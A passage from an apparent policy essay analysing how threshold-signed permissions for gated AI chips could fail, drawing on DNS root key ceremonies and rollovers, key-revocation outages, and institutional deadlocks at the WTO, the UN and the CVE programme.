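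IANA could have moved the ceremony to a complete replica of the facility, in Culpeper, Virginia. After discussing the options with the card holders, it decided to try repairing the safe first. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced a repair on Friday 14 February and a new start at 18:00 UTC on Saturday.

The repair meant drilling through the safe to release the lock, the manufacturer's prescribed method. The organizers expected this to take a few hours, but Davies's *Root KSK Updates* later reported that it took about 20 hours over two days, partly because the safe's unusual materials caused the drilling to trigger the lock's defences against break-ins. On Saturday, Davies's *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) announced that the 18:00 start was no longer possible. By 22:10 UTC the safe was open and workers were fitting a new lock (Davies, 2020). The ceremony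 started three days and four hours late, at 01:00 UTC on 16 February (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020), which was still Saturday afternoon in California.

Internet users noticed nothing because the ceremony was producing signatures for April to June, which nobody needed until 1 April, seven weeks after the ceremony's original date. The organizers were also lucky that three card holders were able to wait. Card holders come from all over the world and usually stay only for the scheduled day and one backup day. If these three had left, the next regular ceremony, which IANA had scheduled for 23 April, would have been too late, and the organizers would have had to bring it forward or arrange an extra one.

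In a weekly 3-of-3 scheme with no slack, a signer that was three days and four hours late would stop every gated chip for that long. At the earlier estimate of $450–870 million a day, the idle equipment would cost $1.4–2.8 billion, not counting customers' losses. If signatures were valid for ten days with a two-day grace period, as in the Monday example, the chips would keep running, with less than two days to spare. Under 2-of-3, they would not need the late signature if the other two arrived.

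One postponement in 40 ceremonies is a rate of 2.5%. If each signer missed 2.5% of weeks, a 3-of-3 scheme would stop nearly four times a year, a 2-of-3 scheme about once in ten years and a 3-of-5 scheme about once in 130 years. But one event is very little evidence, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from below 0.1% to about 13%.

IANA holds its ceremonies quarterly and had seven weeks to spare, so it could wait for a locksmith. A signer with weekly ceremonies and a deadline hours away would probably go straight to its replica site. Staff who opened the same safe every week would get more practice and find many faults sooner. But flying card holders in from around the world every week would be impractical, so the signer would need card holders who lived nearby, and a local emergency could keep all of them away.

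### Signers that fail together

The threshold figures above all assume that signers become unavailable independently of one another. The failure in El Segundo shows how misleading this assumption can be, even within a single organization. If each of seven card holders independently had a 10% chance of being unavailable, fewer than three would be available only about once in 5,700 ceremonies. But all seven cards worked only with HSMs at the site, which were behind the same locked door, so it didn't matter how many card holders were available.

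Backups can fail together too. On 5 March 2026 the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt warned the federal government that it might be unable to decrypt the electronic votes in a referendum three days later. The Federal Chancellery traced the problem to a portable storage device containing a necessary key, according to a statement quoted in Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026). The canton had three USB sticks, but eventually announced that it had tried every way of reading them without success. It therefore could not count 2,048 votes, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026).

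If the sticks were copies of one another and each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. A shared cause is far more likely, such as a mistake in preparing them or a fault in the equipment that wrote them. Sabotage is also possible, and the security researcher who writes Reversemode was still asking about it in April. The cause made no difference to the voters, because their encrypted votes were intact but unreadable.

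International signers could share many causes of failure. Few companies make HSMs, so several bodies might buy the same model and suffer the same firmware fault, or lose the manufacturer's support at the same time. If they all use the same signing software, a mistake in how it handles dates could stop all of them in the same week. A pandemic, a war or widespread flight cancellations could keep custodians in many countries from reaching their sites. Governments might also be considering a pause during some of these crises, which would make it harder to tell whether signing had stopped by accident or on purpose.

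Even rare shared failures can outweigh the benefit of a threshold. Suppose each signer still misses 1% of weeks, but a tenth of those misses come from causes that stop every signer at once. Whatever the threshold, all the signers would then fail together in 0.1% of weeks. A 3-of-5 scheme would have about a 5% chance of an accidental stop each year, about 100 times the earlier figure. The chance for 2-of-3 would be about 6%, so adding two signers would barely help, and neither would going to 4-of-7. To reduce the risk further, the signers would have to use different hardware, software and sites, so that fewer problems could affect all of them at once.

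## What happens if a key is stolen or must be replaced?

Stealing a signing key does not stop any chips, but replacing the stolen key can. A thief who copies a signer's private key can make valid signatures, which keep chips running. The signer still has its own copy and goes on signing every week, so users notice nothing. The theft starts to matter when the signers want a pause, because the thief can then issue the signatures they are withholding. To prevent this, the signers have to make chips reject the stolen key and accept a new one, and any chip that rejects the old key before it accepts the new one will halt. Routine replacement of an ageing key carries the same risk.

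In some designs, a thief could also stop chips deliberately. If chips accept stop orders signed with the same keys, the thief can issue one. Petrie's firmware accepts a licence only if its serial number is higher than any the chip has used. A thief could issue a licence with the highest possible number, and a chip that loaded it would then reject every genuine licence. A designer could prevent this by limiting how much the number can increase from one licence to the next.

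A signer might not discover a theft for a long time. HSMs make it hard to copy a key directly, but a thief who obtained a backup and the means to decrypt it would leave the original untouched. Buterin's suggestion that chips could require proof of publication on a blockchain would help reveal a theft, because using the stolen key would mean publishing a signature that the signer had not made.

### Leave the key in force or withdraw it?

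If a thief has every key that the chips require, the signers have two options. They can keep the keys valid while they prepare new ones, but until they finish, the thief could sign permissions that keep anyone's chips running during a pause. Or they can revoke the keys immediately by telling chips to reject them, but then every chip that does not yet accept the new keys would halt when its current permission ran out.

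In ordinary times, waiting to revoke stolen keys does less harm than revoking them immediately. With a global signature, the thief can then only authorize chips that the signers would have authorized anyway. If the signers thought there was a 2% chance of needing a pause in any given year, the chance of needing one in a particular month would be about 1 in 600, whereas immediate revocation would certainly stop some chips. The 1 in 600 figure is probably too low, since someone who steals the keys may well expect a pause. Waiting is also riskier with per-chip licences, because the thief could license smuggled chips straight away.

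The signers need to replace the keys before a pause begins, while owners still rely on the genuine weekly message and the revocation notice can travel inside it. An owner can keep a revocation notice from reaching the chip, just as they can with a stop order. During a pause, honest owners' chips would already have halted, and an owner who was getting signatures from the thief would have no reason to let the notice through. However, a mistake made before a pause would interrupt the most work.

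Buterin's 3-of-3 rule makes the theft of a single key much easier to handle. The thief still needs signatures from the other two bodies, so the chips stop if those two withhold them. The robbed signer can no longer impose a pause alone, since the thief can sign in its place, but a pause that all three want still works. Owners also cannot keep the revocation notice from reaching their chips, because the chips still need fresh messages from the two signers whose keys are safe. The signers could take months to replace the stolen key. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a thief with one key needs only one willing signer to keep the chips running, and a thief with two keys can do so alone.

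The signers also need a rule for approving new keys, and both obvious rules have problems. If two signers could replace the third's key, they could install one of their own whenever the third refused to sign, so 3-of-3 would in practice become 2-of-3. If all three had to approve with their existing keys, a signer whose key was stolen could still approve a new one, because it would still have its own copy, but a signer that had lost its key could not.

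### How a new root key becomes trusted

The DNS root, whose postponed key ceremony we described in the previous section, is a working example of how to replace a key on devices that nobody controls centrally. These devices are resolvers, the servers that look up internet names for users. Many resolvers validate the answers they receive, meaning they check the signatures and return an error if the check fails. A validating resolver stores the public half of the root's KSK as its trust anchor.

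Most names in the DNS have a higher level that can confirm a change of key, but nothing stands above the root. As APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) explains, IANA therefore has to publish the new root key in the root zone, the top-level file of the DNS, and sign it with the old one. Resolvers then follow an internet standard called RFC 5011. Slides from DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* give the dates for the latest replacement, in which KSK-2024 took over from KSK-2017:

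1. IANA generated the new key at a ceremony in April 2024 and copied it to its second site in July.
2. On 11 January 2025 it added the new public key to the list of keys in the root zone. It signed the list with the old key.
3. A resolver that saw the new key in a validly signed list started a timer. After 30 days, on 10 February 2025 at the earliest, it added the key to those it trusted.
4. On 11 October 2026 IANA began signing the list with the new key alone. A resolver that had not accepted the new key could no longer validate anything.
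5. On 11 January 2027 IANA is due to mark the old key as revoked, which tells resolvers to stop trusting it.
6. On 29 April 2027 it plans to delete the old private key.

The 30-day wait ensures that a resolver sees the new key in at least two validly signed lists before accepting it. It also limits the damage from a theft. A thief with the old key could sign a list containing his own key, but IANA would have a month to notice and revoke the old key before resolvers accepted the thief's.

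IANA waited 20 months longer than the timer required because not every resolver updates itself. According to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, software vendors often distribute new trust anchors through their ordinary updates, which reach users on the vendors' schedules. Some administrators install keys by hand. A resolver can also run the timer correctly but fail to save the key because it lacks permission to write to its disk. Wessels and Arends (2026), of Verisign and ICANN, asked administrators to check for this fault. Verisign maintains the root zone, and ICANN is the non-profit responsible for IANA's work.

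A gated chip could follow a similar procedure. The weekly message could list the new key, and a chip could accept that key after receiving it in four or five messages in a row. But a chip that spent those weeks in a warehouse would still trust only the old key. The signers would need to keep the old key's signature on the new one and send it to any chip that had missed the change.

### When the old key cannot vouch for the new one

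This method works only while the old key is available and trustworthy. If IANA had lost KSK-2017, it could not have signed a list containing KSK-2024, and no resolver would have started its timer. If a thief had a copy, the thief could also sign new keys, and resolvers could not distinguish them from IANA's. In either case, IANA would have to rely on vendors' software updates and on administrators changing settings by hand.

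A software update that replaces the signers' keys on the chips would itself need a signature, normally the manufacturer's. Anyone with the manufacturer's update key could install new signing keys and overrule all three international bodies. A pause would then depend on the chipmaker and whichever government could give it orders, which would defeat much of the purpose of having several independent signers. But without a way to replace keys, a thief could keep using stolen ones, and chips whose signing keys were lost would stay off. The signers could put the update key under a threshold of its own, perhaps with different custodians, but they would then have to protect that key from loss and theft too.

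Replacing a key in an emergency is easier if devices already trust a second one. From February 2025, most resolvers that reported their keys accepted both KSK-2017 and KSK-2024. In an emergency IANA could presumably have switched early, though this would have broken the resolvers that were not ready. An IANA notice calls the nearly two years between the new key's publication and its use a standby period. The two keys were stored in different makes of HSM but at the same two sites, so one fire or break-in could have threatened both.

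### Eight years with one key

APNIC gives five years as the nominal lifetime of a root key, but IANA has never replaced one that quickly. The 2010 key was in use for eight years, and so was its successor.

ICANN planned the first replacement for 11 October 2017. In the preceding months, it started to receive data from a new feature that lets resolvers report which root keys they trust. The reports were confusing. According to Wessels and Arends, some resolvers listed keys that the root had never used, and others seemed to have the new key at one moment and only the old key at the next, perhaps because several machines shared an address. ICANN postponed the change for a year and used the time to study the reports and contact operators who seemed unprepared and developers who had not added the new key to their software.

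The change took place at 16:00 UTC on 11 October 2018, according to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018). A few operators had trouble, but ICANN reported that nothing suggested a failure serious enough to go back to the old key. ICANN had that safeguard because the old key was intact and resolvers still trusted it. After a theft, the signers would not want to use the old key again.

The next replacement was planned for 2021. According to slides from NOG.fi, a Finnish group of network operators, the pandemic prevented the people needed for the ceremonies from travelling in 2020 and 2021, and normal ceremonies resumed only in 2022. IANA generated a new key, KSK-2023, in April 2023 but never used it.

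At about that time, a participant in the ceremonies recalls in Root.cz's *V neděli 11. října proběhne rotace klíče kořenové zóny, zkontrolujte resolvery* (2026), news came that the manufacturer would stop making and supporting the AEP Keyper, the HSM model in which IANA kept KSK-2023. IANA chose a Thales model to replace it but could not move the key to the new devices, so it abandoned KSK-2023 and generated KSK-2024 on the new hardware.

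Abandoning KSK-2023 delayed IANA by about a year, and it was possible only because no resolver depended on the key yet. If a chip manufacturer had already hardwired the public key, the signer would have had to keep the unsupported HSMs working, with whatever spare devices it could find, until the last of those chips retired. If a manufacturer hardwired the same key into new chips for three years, and each chip ran for six, the private key would have to stay usable for nine years, longer than either of the first two root keys was in use. Before a manufacturer hardwired a key, the signer would need to confirm, by trying it, that it could move the private key to another make of HSM.

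### The switch of October 2026

By 2026 ICANN and Verisign had better data. Wessels and Arends found that about 500 days after KSK-2024 was published, more than 95% of the resolvers that reported which keys they trusted included it. About 3.5% still listed the 2010 key, although IANA had revoked it in 2019.

These percentages count resolvers, but one resolver may serve a single laptop and another millions of people. Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, tried to count users instead. He used online advertisements that make a viewer's browser look up specially constructed domain names. For some of these names, a resolver that supports the test answers normally if it trusts a particular key and returns an error if it does not, while for others it does the reverse.

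Huston's results for April 2026, which APNIC published, suggested that fewer than 20% of users behind validating resolvers had the new key, 14 months after resolvers could first have accepted it. Even among users whose resolvers clearly reported trusting the old key, slightly under half seemed to have the new one. Huston thought this improbable. When he added another name to the test on 20 April, the share of users with the new key fell from 17% to 12%, and another 7% had resolvers that reported not trusting it. Other resolvers gave contradictory answers.

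Part of the trouble is that a computer that receives the error code usually asks another resolver. If that resolver does not support the test, its normal answer hides the error. Huston also had to infer the results from whether browsers tried to fetch a tiny image, and some browsers stopped before completing every test.

Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reported no major disruption in the first days after the switch. Failures could still appear later, because resolvers may keep the old list of keys for up to two days. On the Monday morning after the switch, Google's public resolver was still giving out the list signed with the old key.

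ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. Domain Brief describes two cases from online forums. In one, an administrator wrote that mail servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system had been unable to look up signed names since the Sunday of the switch, so email was piling up. In the other, the owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key.

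Huston's April figures had suggested far more trouble than this. Some of the resolvers that seemed unprepared may have had the new key and reported wrongly, as happened in 2017. Some users may have had a second resolver that took over when the first one failed. Some operators may have fixed the problem, or switched off validation, before many people noticed. A gated chip would have no second device to fall back on, and its owner could not switch off the check without defeating the gate. The small effect in the DNS is therefore weak evidence that gated chips would change keys as easily. If 1% of them failed to accept a new key, equipment worth about $8–10 billion would stand idle until somebody fixed it, based on the earlier estimate of $810–950 billion for the whole stock.

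### Keys withdrawn too early

IANA published its new root key 21 months before using it. The registry for .AL, Albania's top-level domain, left no such interval when it changed its own key on 3 July 2026. The root zone holds a fingerprint of each signed top-level domain's key, and validating resolvers reject a key that does not match. At about 14:15 UTC, according to Cloudflare's *A broken DNSSEC rollover took down .AL*, the registry replaced its published key while the root zone still had the old fingerprint. Validating resolvers could no longer accept any answer about .AL names, including those of Albania's government services, banks and media. Failures built up as resolvers' stored answers expired.

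At about 17:00 the registry withdrew the new key without restoring the old one, so it was publishing no key. Names began to work again at about 19:15, when the registry removed the fingerprint from the root zone. Resolvers then treated .AL as an unsigned domain and stopped checking its signatures. Some users got service back two hours earlier because Cloudflare had suspended checking for .AL on its large public resolver. A chip signer could not end an outage this way, because chips that accepted unsigned messages would no longer be gated.

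Large technology companies make similar mistakes. On 15 March 2021, people around the world could not sign in to Teams, Office 365 and other services that relied on Azure Active Directory, Microsoft's identity system. When a user logs in, this system issues a signed token, and applications check the token against a public list of Microsoft's keys. An automated process regularly removed keys that were no longer in use. According to Microsoft's post-incident report, staff had marked one key to be kept longer than usual for a complicated migration, but a bug made the process ignore the mark. At 19:00 UTC the key disappeared from the list, and applications that fetched the new list began to reject valid tokens. Microsoft put the key back about two hours later, but some applications took longer to recover because they had stored the faulty list.

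Both outages happened during routine maintenance, with no thief involved, and lasted only hours because the operators could reverse or bypass the change remotely. Reversing a revocation on a gated chip would be harder. If the chip can be made to accept a revoked key again, an owner working with the thief can use the same method to restore a stolen key. A secure design would therefore probably make revocation permanent, for example by blowing a tiny fuse in the circuit, so revoking the wrong key by mistake could not be undone.

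### Successor keys inside the chip

Manufacturers could avoid much of this by building successor keys into each chip. The circuit would contain the public halves of, say, three keys for each signer, and use only one at a time. Each signer would store the private halves of the spare keys, unused, at separate sites. To retire its current key, the signer would use the next one to sign a message telling the chip to switch. The chip would then permanently disable the old key. The switch would not require the old key, so it would work whether the signer had lost that key or a thief had copied it.

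This would work with Petrie's security blocks even though nobody can write a new key to them after manufacture, because all the keys are there from the start. A few extra public keys should take little space, since one circuit can check signatures under any of them. With a 1% annual risk of losing each key, one spare per signer would cut the five-year chance of permanently disabling a 3-of-3 fleet from 14% to about 0.7%. That is the same as for 2-of-3 without spares, but one refusal would still be enough for a pause. As before, this assumes that the losses are independent. A spare kept in the same safe as the key it was meant to replace would add very little protection.

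Spare keys have drawbacks as a defense against theft. A thief who stole an unused spare could activate it, which would disable the genuine key. A signer that has used its last spare also can't replace the next key it loses. And a chip owner who was already getting all the signatures he needed from a thief could keep the activation message from reaching his chips.

For a planned change, the signers could switch keys gradually. APNIC notes that operators of ordinary DNS zones can sign records with two keys at once. Chip signers could likewise sign each weekly message with both the old and the new key, and a chip would need to accept only one of them. The signers would stop using the old key once they were confident that all the chips accepted the new one. If the chips never report back, the signers would lack reliable data on this, as ICANN did in 2017.

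They could, however, run a trial. In the earlier Monday example, a signature can be up to five days late without harm. The signers could publish a Monday signature made only with the new key. Any chip that rejected it would keep running on the previous week's permission and could warn its operator. If the signers then published the old key's signature by Thursday, no chip would stop. With no outage slack, the same trial would halt every chip that was not ready. A trial would also be of little use after a theft, because the signers would want to retire the old key quickly.

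### Separate keys for each batch

Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips. A thief with the keys for one batch could then authorize only that batch, and a failed key replacement would stop only that batch. But separate keys would also make it possible to exempt some batches, which Buterin's global signature is meant to prevent.

A chip could instead require valid signatures for every batch before it ran, which would restore the all-or-nothing rule. But then losing the keys for any one batch would stop all of them, which would remove the main benefit of separate keys. Chips already in use would also need an update to recognize the keys of later batches. A weaker version would require signers to publish all their signatures, so that everyone could see which batches they had left out, but the chips would not enforce anything. The choice depends on whether selective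 exemptions or failed key changes are the more serious danger, and Buterin thinks exemptions are.

### Changing the algorithm

A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out private keys from the public keys in common use today. If all three signers used vulnerable algorithms, its owner could forge all three signatures, so 3-of-3 would offer no protection. Nobody has built such a machine, but chips with hardwired keys might still be running when somebody does. APNIC considers quantum computers less of a concern for secrets that have to last five years or less, and points to the long-lived root key as the exception among DNS keys. A key that has to serve a generation of chips for nine years would raise the same concern as the root key.

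Replacing an algorithm is harder than replacing a key, because the device also needs new software or circuits to check the new kind of signature. The root of the DNS has used the RSA algorithm since 2010, and the key change in October 2026 kept it, according to ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026). Domain Brief reports that ICANN intends to generate a key for a newer algorithm, ECDSA, in 2027 and to retire the RSA key in 2029. But a large quantum computer could break both algorithms, so the root will need at least one more change of algorithm after that.

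Quantum-resistant signatures for the DNS were still being tested in 2026. Root.cz's *Výzvy při nasazení postkvantových algoritmů v DNSSEC* explains that they are much larger than present ones, so answers may no longer fit into the small packets that the DNS normally uses. A signature under ML-DSA, one of the new American standards, takes up at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common ECDSA signature. The extra size would hardly matter for a weekly global signature, and even the two billion daily licences for Petrie's security blocks would total only about five terabytes worldwide.

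Changing the signature algorithm is difficult for chips because the circuit that checks the signature has to be in place when they leave the factory. A manufacturer could include circuits for both an old and a new algorithm and require both signatures. But losing the keys for either would then stop the chip, as with Petrie's mixed security blocks.

Another option is to start with hash-based signatures, a well-studied kind that should resist quantum computers. Each hash-based key can make only a fixed number of signatures. This suits a body that signs once a week, because a key good for 1,024 signatures would last almost 20 years. However, the signer must keep an exact record of which parts of the key it has used, because using the same part for two different messages can let an attacker forge signatures on other messages. A signer that restored an out-of-date backup after a fire could reuse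 a part without noticing, and would then have to replace the key as if it had been stolen.

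## What happens if a signing body is deadlocked, unfunded or dissolved?

A signer with safe keys and working equipment can still fail to sign. Its custodians also need wages, a building they can enter, a mandate that covers the task, and somebody with the authority to order the signature. An international body can lose any of these without deciding to pause AI, and the loss can take far longer to repair than a broken lock. IANA got into its jammed safe within days, but the World Trade Organization (WTO) has been unable to fill the empty seats on its appeals body for about seven years.

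The warnings and durations in this table are rough estimates, since much depends on each body's rules.

| Cause | How signing stops | Likely warning | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quorum | Too few members attend to authorize the signature | Hours to days | Days, or months in a boycott |
| Vacant posts | Officials' terms end and members cannot agree on successors | Months to years, because terms end on known dates | Years |
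| Lapsed mandate | The permission to sign expires before members renew it | Months, though the vote may be uncertain until the last day | Weeks, or for good if a member wants it to end |
| No money | The body cannot pay custodians, rent or suppliers | Months for a cash shortage, perhaps a day for a contract | Days to months |
| Staff sent home | The body or its host government closes the building | Days to weeks | Usually weeks, until a budget passes |
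| Sanctions or war | Banks, suppliers or custodians cannot serve the site | None to months | Years |
| A member's withdrawal | The body loses that member's money, staff or premises | Months, if the treaty requires notice | Years |
| Court order | A judge forbids signing or freezes accounts | Days to months | Weeks to years, until an appeal succeeds |

International organizations usually have immunity from national courts, so a court order is more likely to stop a contractor that runs the signing equipment than the signer itself.

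### Empty seats at the WTO

The WTO's Appellate Body hears appeals against rulings in trade disputes between governments. The WTO's member governments must appoint its members by consensus, and the United States has blocked new appointments, alleging that the body overstepped its mandate. Seats stayed empty as members' terms ended, and the body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026).

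The deadlock continued in late 2026. On 24 November, Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies, and the United States again refused (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). The United States says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that governments had never agreed to, and at the October meeting it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. It also rejects the argument that the body should operate fully while members are still discussing reform.

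Most of the WTO kept working. The Jakarta Post reports that members had brought 55 new disputes by October despite the paralysis. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the director-general, called it a "myth" that the system is not functioning, but she conceded that a government that loses a case can appeal "into the void", where nobody can rule on it. A chip signer could fail in the same partial way, with the rest of the organization still working and only the post that authorizes the signature vacant.

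In 2020, some governments set up an interim substitute under which members agree to take appeals to arbitration. At the time of the WTO statement in EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, it had 61 members and had resolved two appeals. It covers only disputes between members. A similar group could not easily replace a chip signer, because a chip with a hardwired trust anchor would reject a new body's signature even if governments agreed to respect that body's decisions.

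### Eight months of warnings at the United Nations

The United Nations came close to running out of money in 2026. *UN warns of risk of 'imminent financial collapse'* (Massoud, 2026) reported in January that Secretary-General António Guterres expected the money to run out by July. Members had ended 2025 owing a record $1.56 billion, and the UN may not borrow from banks. It had previously handled late payments by slowing its spending until the money came, but a UN official said the problem this time was non-payment. If the cash ran out, the UN would have to close its New York headquarters by August and cancel the September gathering of world leaders.

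One of the UN's own rules made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period, the UN had to credit unspent funds against members' future dues, even if the funds were unspent because members had never paid them. According to United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026), missing payments force the UN to underspend, which creates credits that reduce the next year's income. On 30 June the General Assembly agreed to a four-year trial of a new rule, under which the UN returns money only if it has the cash. The controller said this was not a complete fix and that there was no cash for the regular budget beyond August, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026).

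In September, the United States paid $725 million towards the UN's regular budget and China paid $641.4 million, Press Trust of India reported in *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). Members still owed $1.46 billion for the regular budget, and one member owed over 90% of that. Including peacekeeping, the United States owed more than $4 billion.

A signer in this position would have had about eight months to prepare. But the forecast date moved from July to mid-August and then to the end of August, and after two missed dates operators might stop taking such warnings seriously. The signer could also protect its budget for signing, since a weekly ceremony costs very little compared with running a large organization. Bodies short of cash do pay some bills before others. In the spring, by its own account, the United Nations was up to date on payments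 for peacekeeping troops but three quarters behind on payments for the equipment that countries lend to missions. Protecting the signing budget would not help, though, if the building closed with the HSMs inside.

The UN case also shows how much power a large contributor can have without a formal veto. The United States is responsible for paying 22% of the regular budget. If a signer depended that heavily on one government, a late payment from that government could threaten its ability to sign, even if every other member had paid.

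### One day's notice

Contracts can fail much faster. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme under a contract with CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The programme gives every publicly known software flaw a standard identifier, which security teams around the world use to track it. On 15 April 2025, MITRE confirmed that the funding would lapse the next day. CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The programme's board had little more notice than the public, since MITRE's letter to it came the same week, according to CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract*.

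CISA and MITRE described the cause differently. Hartman, then acting head of cybersecurity at CISA, wrote that the problem was a "contract administration issue", not funding, and that CISA resolved it before the contract lapsed. A MITRE vice-president said CISA had "identified incremental funding", according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. The contract already contained an option to continue until 16 March 2026, so CISA needed only to exercise it. If Hartman's account is right, late paperwork nearly interrupted a service that the whole industry relied on, even though the sponsor had the money and wanted to continue.

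The extension did not lead to another crisis in 2026. In January, the programme's board heard that there would be no "funding cliff" in March, according to an article reposted on longform.social. But the board could not see the new contract's terms, according to ChannelNews' *Le financement du programme CVE finalement pérennisé par la Cisa*. In June, DiMolfetta's *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (2026) reported plans to write CISA's role into law.

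A short lapse would have hurt CVE users less than it would hurt the owners of gated chips. Security teams could have kept using the existing catalogue while new entries fell behind, whereas a chip stops computing once its signature expires. Signers would therefore need to publish the end date of every contract that signing depends on, including those for HSM maintenance and site rental, so that outsiders could notice an approaching deadline.

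### Members that leave

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered American agencies to stop participating in and funding 66 international organizations, 31 of them UN entities. *Trump signs order to withdraw US from 66 international organisations* (Goel, 2026) lists the International Law Commission and several UN regional commissions among them. In September the United States also left the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia and Belarus had left before (Lee, 2026, *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel*). More countries were also leaving the International Criminal Court as the United States increased its pressure on it, according to *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (ABC News, 2026).

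An organization can usually survive one member's departure, so a withdrawal would seldom stop signing at once. A withdrawal would be more serious if the departing member housed the signing site, employed the custodians or paid most of the budget. Sanctions could have a similar effect even if no member left, because the signer's bank might refuse to pay salaries and its HSM supplier might stop making repairs.

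A government that left a signing body would lose its say over whether its own data centres could run, because its chips would still need the body's signature. That is a strong reason to stay, and the American withdrawals offer some support for this. *Trump orders US out of 66 “wasteful” international organizations* (MercoPress, 2026) reports that the United States is remaining in standard-setting agencies where it competes directly with China, such as the International Telecommunication Union. A body that could switch off the world's AI chips would matter even more to both countries. But a government determined to leave could order its manufacturers to build chips without the gate.

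Buterin's scheme would need three bodies that keep working for the life of the chips. In *d/acc* he writes that the world is becoming less cooperative and that many powerful actors now pursue their own interests more openly. He does not discuss how this would affect the signers.

### Too long for a grace period

A few days of slack would cover a jammed safe or a missed flight. It would also cover some political brinkmanship, since negotiators who leave an agreement until the last night can easily miss by a day. CISA extended the CVE contract within hours of the deadline, and the UN's two largest contributors paid in the month after its cash was due to run out.

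No practical grace period can cover a long deadlock. Chips would have to run for seven years after their last signature to survive a vacancy as long as the Appellate Body's, and an intended pause would then take seven years to begin. Without that grace period, a one-year stop would waste $160–320 billion in idle equipment, at the earlier estimate of $450–870 million a day. After seven years, most of the chips would have reached the end of their useful lives.

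A chip signer's deadlock would probably end much sooner than the WTO's. Governments can tolerate an idle Appellate Body because it does most of them little immediate harm, but a worldwide chip shutdown would put them under heavy pressure from the first hour. The danger is that they would settle the dispute by giving the blocking government whatever it wanted, or by telling manufacturers to disable the gate permanently.

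The risk also depends on how often signers need fresh approval. Suppose that each of the three signers needs its members to renew its mandate every year, and that each renewal independently has a 2% chance of failing. At least one renewal would fail in about 6% of years, and the chance of a failure within five years would be about 26%. With five-year mandates and the same 2% chance per renewal, the five-year risk would fall to about 6%. But members would have fewer opportunities to supervise the signer or to end its role if it abused its power.

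Who renews the mandate could matter even more. If that were the UN Security Council's job, any of its five permanent members could end the mandate by vetoing its renewal. Prothom Alo's *Guterres warns UN could run out of cash by July* (2026) described the Council as paralysed by tensions between the United States on one side and Russia and China on the other.

### What could one signer demand?

Under a 3-of-3 rule, each signer can stop all the chips, so it can ask for something in return for signing, even something unrelated to AI. A signer whose members owe it dues could ask for the money, and they would have good reason to pay. Leaving the world's AI equipment idle for two to three days would cost as much as the $1.46 billion owed to the UN's regular budget in October. A government with influence over a signer could ask for the end of a tariff or the release of frozen assets.

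A threat works only if others believe it. A signer whose members owned many of the gated chips would be less convincing, because carrying out its threat would hurt those members. Governments with few gated chips would lose less and could hold out for longer. They might also have the strongest grievances, if they felt the benefits of AI were going elsewhere. Other members could refuse to give in, to discourage further demands, but each day of refusal would cost them hundreds of millions of dollars.

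The United States' position at the WTO is similar, although its demand is related to the body it is blocking. It wants changes in how the organization settles disputes, and the vacancies give other members a reason to negotiate. Colombia and its partners say the reform talks should not keep the Appellate Body from working, but their 102 attempts to separate the two issues have failed.

Whether a deadlock stops the chips depends largely on what the signing body's members vote on. If they have to approve each signature by consensus, any one of them can stop the chips by objecting. If their staff have a standing instruction to sign every week until the members decide by consensus to stop, a single objector can block only the decision to stop. WTO rules contain both arrangements. Appointing an appeals judge requires a consensus in favour, so one government has been able to prevent appointments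 for years. But when a country requests a dispute panel for the second time, the panel goes ahead unless there is a consensus against it. The United States objected at the November meeting to Brazil's request for a panel to judge US tariffs, but that can delay the panel only until Brazil asks again at a later meeting.

A standing instruction to keep signing would remove most of the leverage from weekly votes, but it would not help if the body's money or mandate ran out. A deadlocked body would also keep signing during the kind of emergency the scheme exists for. Letting chips run when no new signatures arrive would carry the same risk.

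### Deadlock or pause?

When a signature fails to arrive, the chips' owners and other governments need to know whether the signer withheld it deliberately. If the signer were deadlocked, they would look for ways to restart the chips, such as a new key or a firmware change, and nobody would object on safety grounds. The same efforts would defeat a deliberate pause. A government might break a pause in good faith if it mistook it for a deadlock. If it instead mistook a deadlock for a pause, it might leave its hospitals and banks without AI services for weeks because of a budget dispute.

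Some participants would have reasons to blur the difference. Suppose a government wants AI development to stop but cannot persuade any signer to refuse. It could block the appointment of the official who authorizes signatures, giving the candidate's experience or nationality as its reason. The chips would stop once the post was empty, without the government ever having to argue for a pause. This method is slow because the government has to wait for a term to end, but it would have more frequent chances if a mandate or budget needed regular renewal. Conversely, a government holding out for money could claim to be worried about safety.

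Published records would help show why signing had stopped. The WTO reports which government objected to the appointments and what reasons it gave, so outsiders know why the seats are empty. Signers could also agree to publish a signed statement whenever they withheld a signature on purpose, which would prove that the key still worked and that the body had made a decision. If no statement appeared, others could presume a failure. But a member that wanted a pause without admitting it could also block the statement, and a signer under political pressure might prefer to let others believe it was deadlocked.

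### The case for easy refusal

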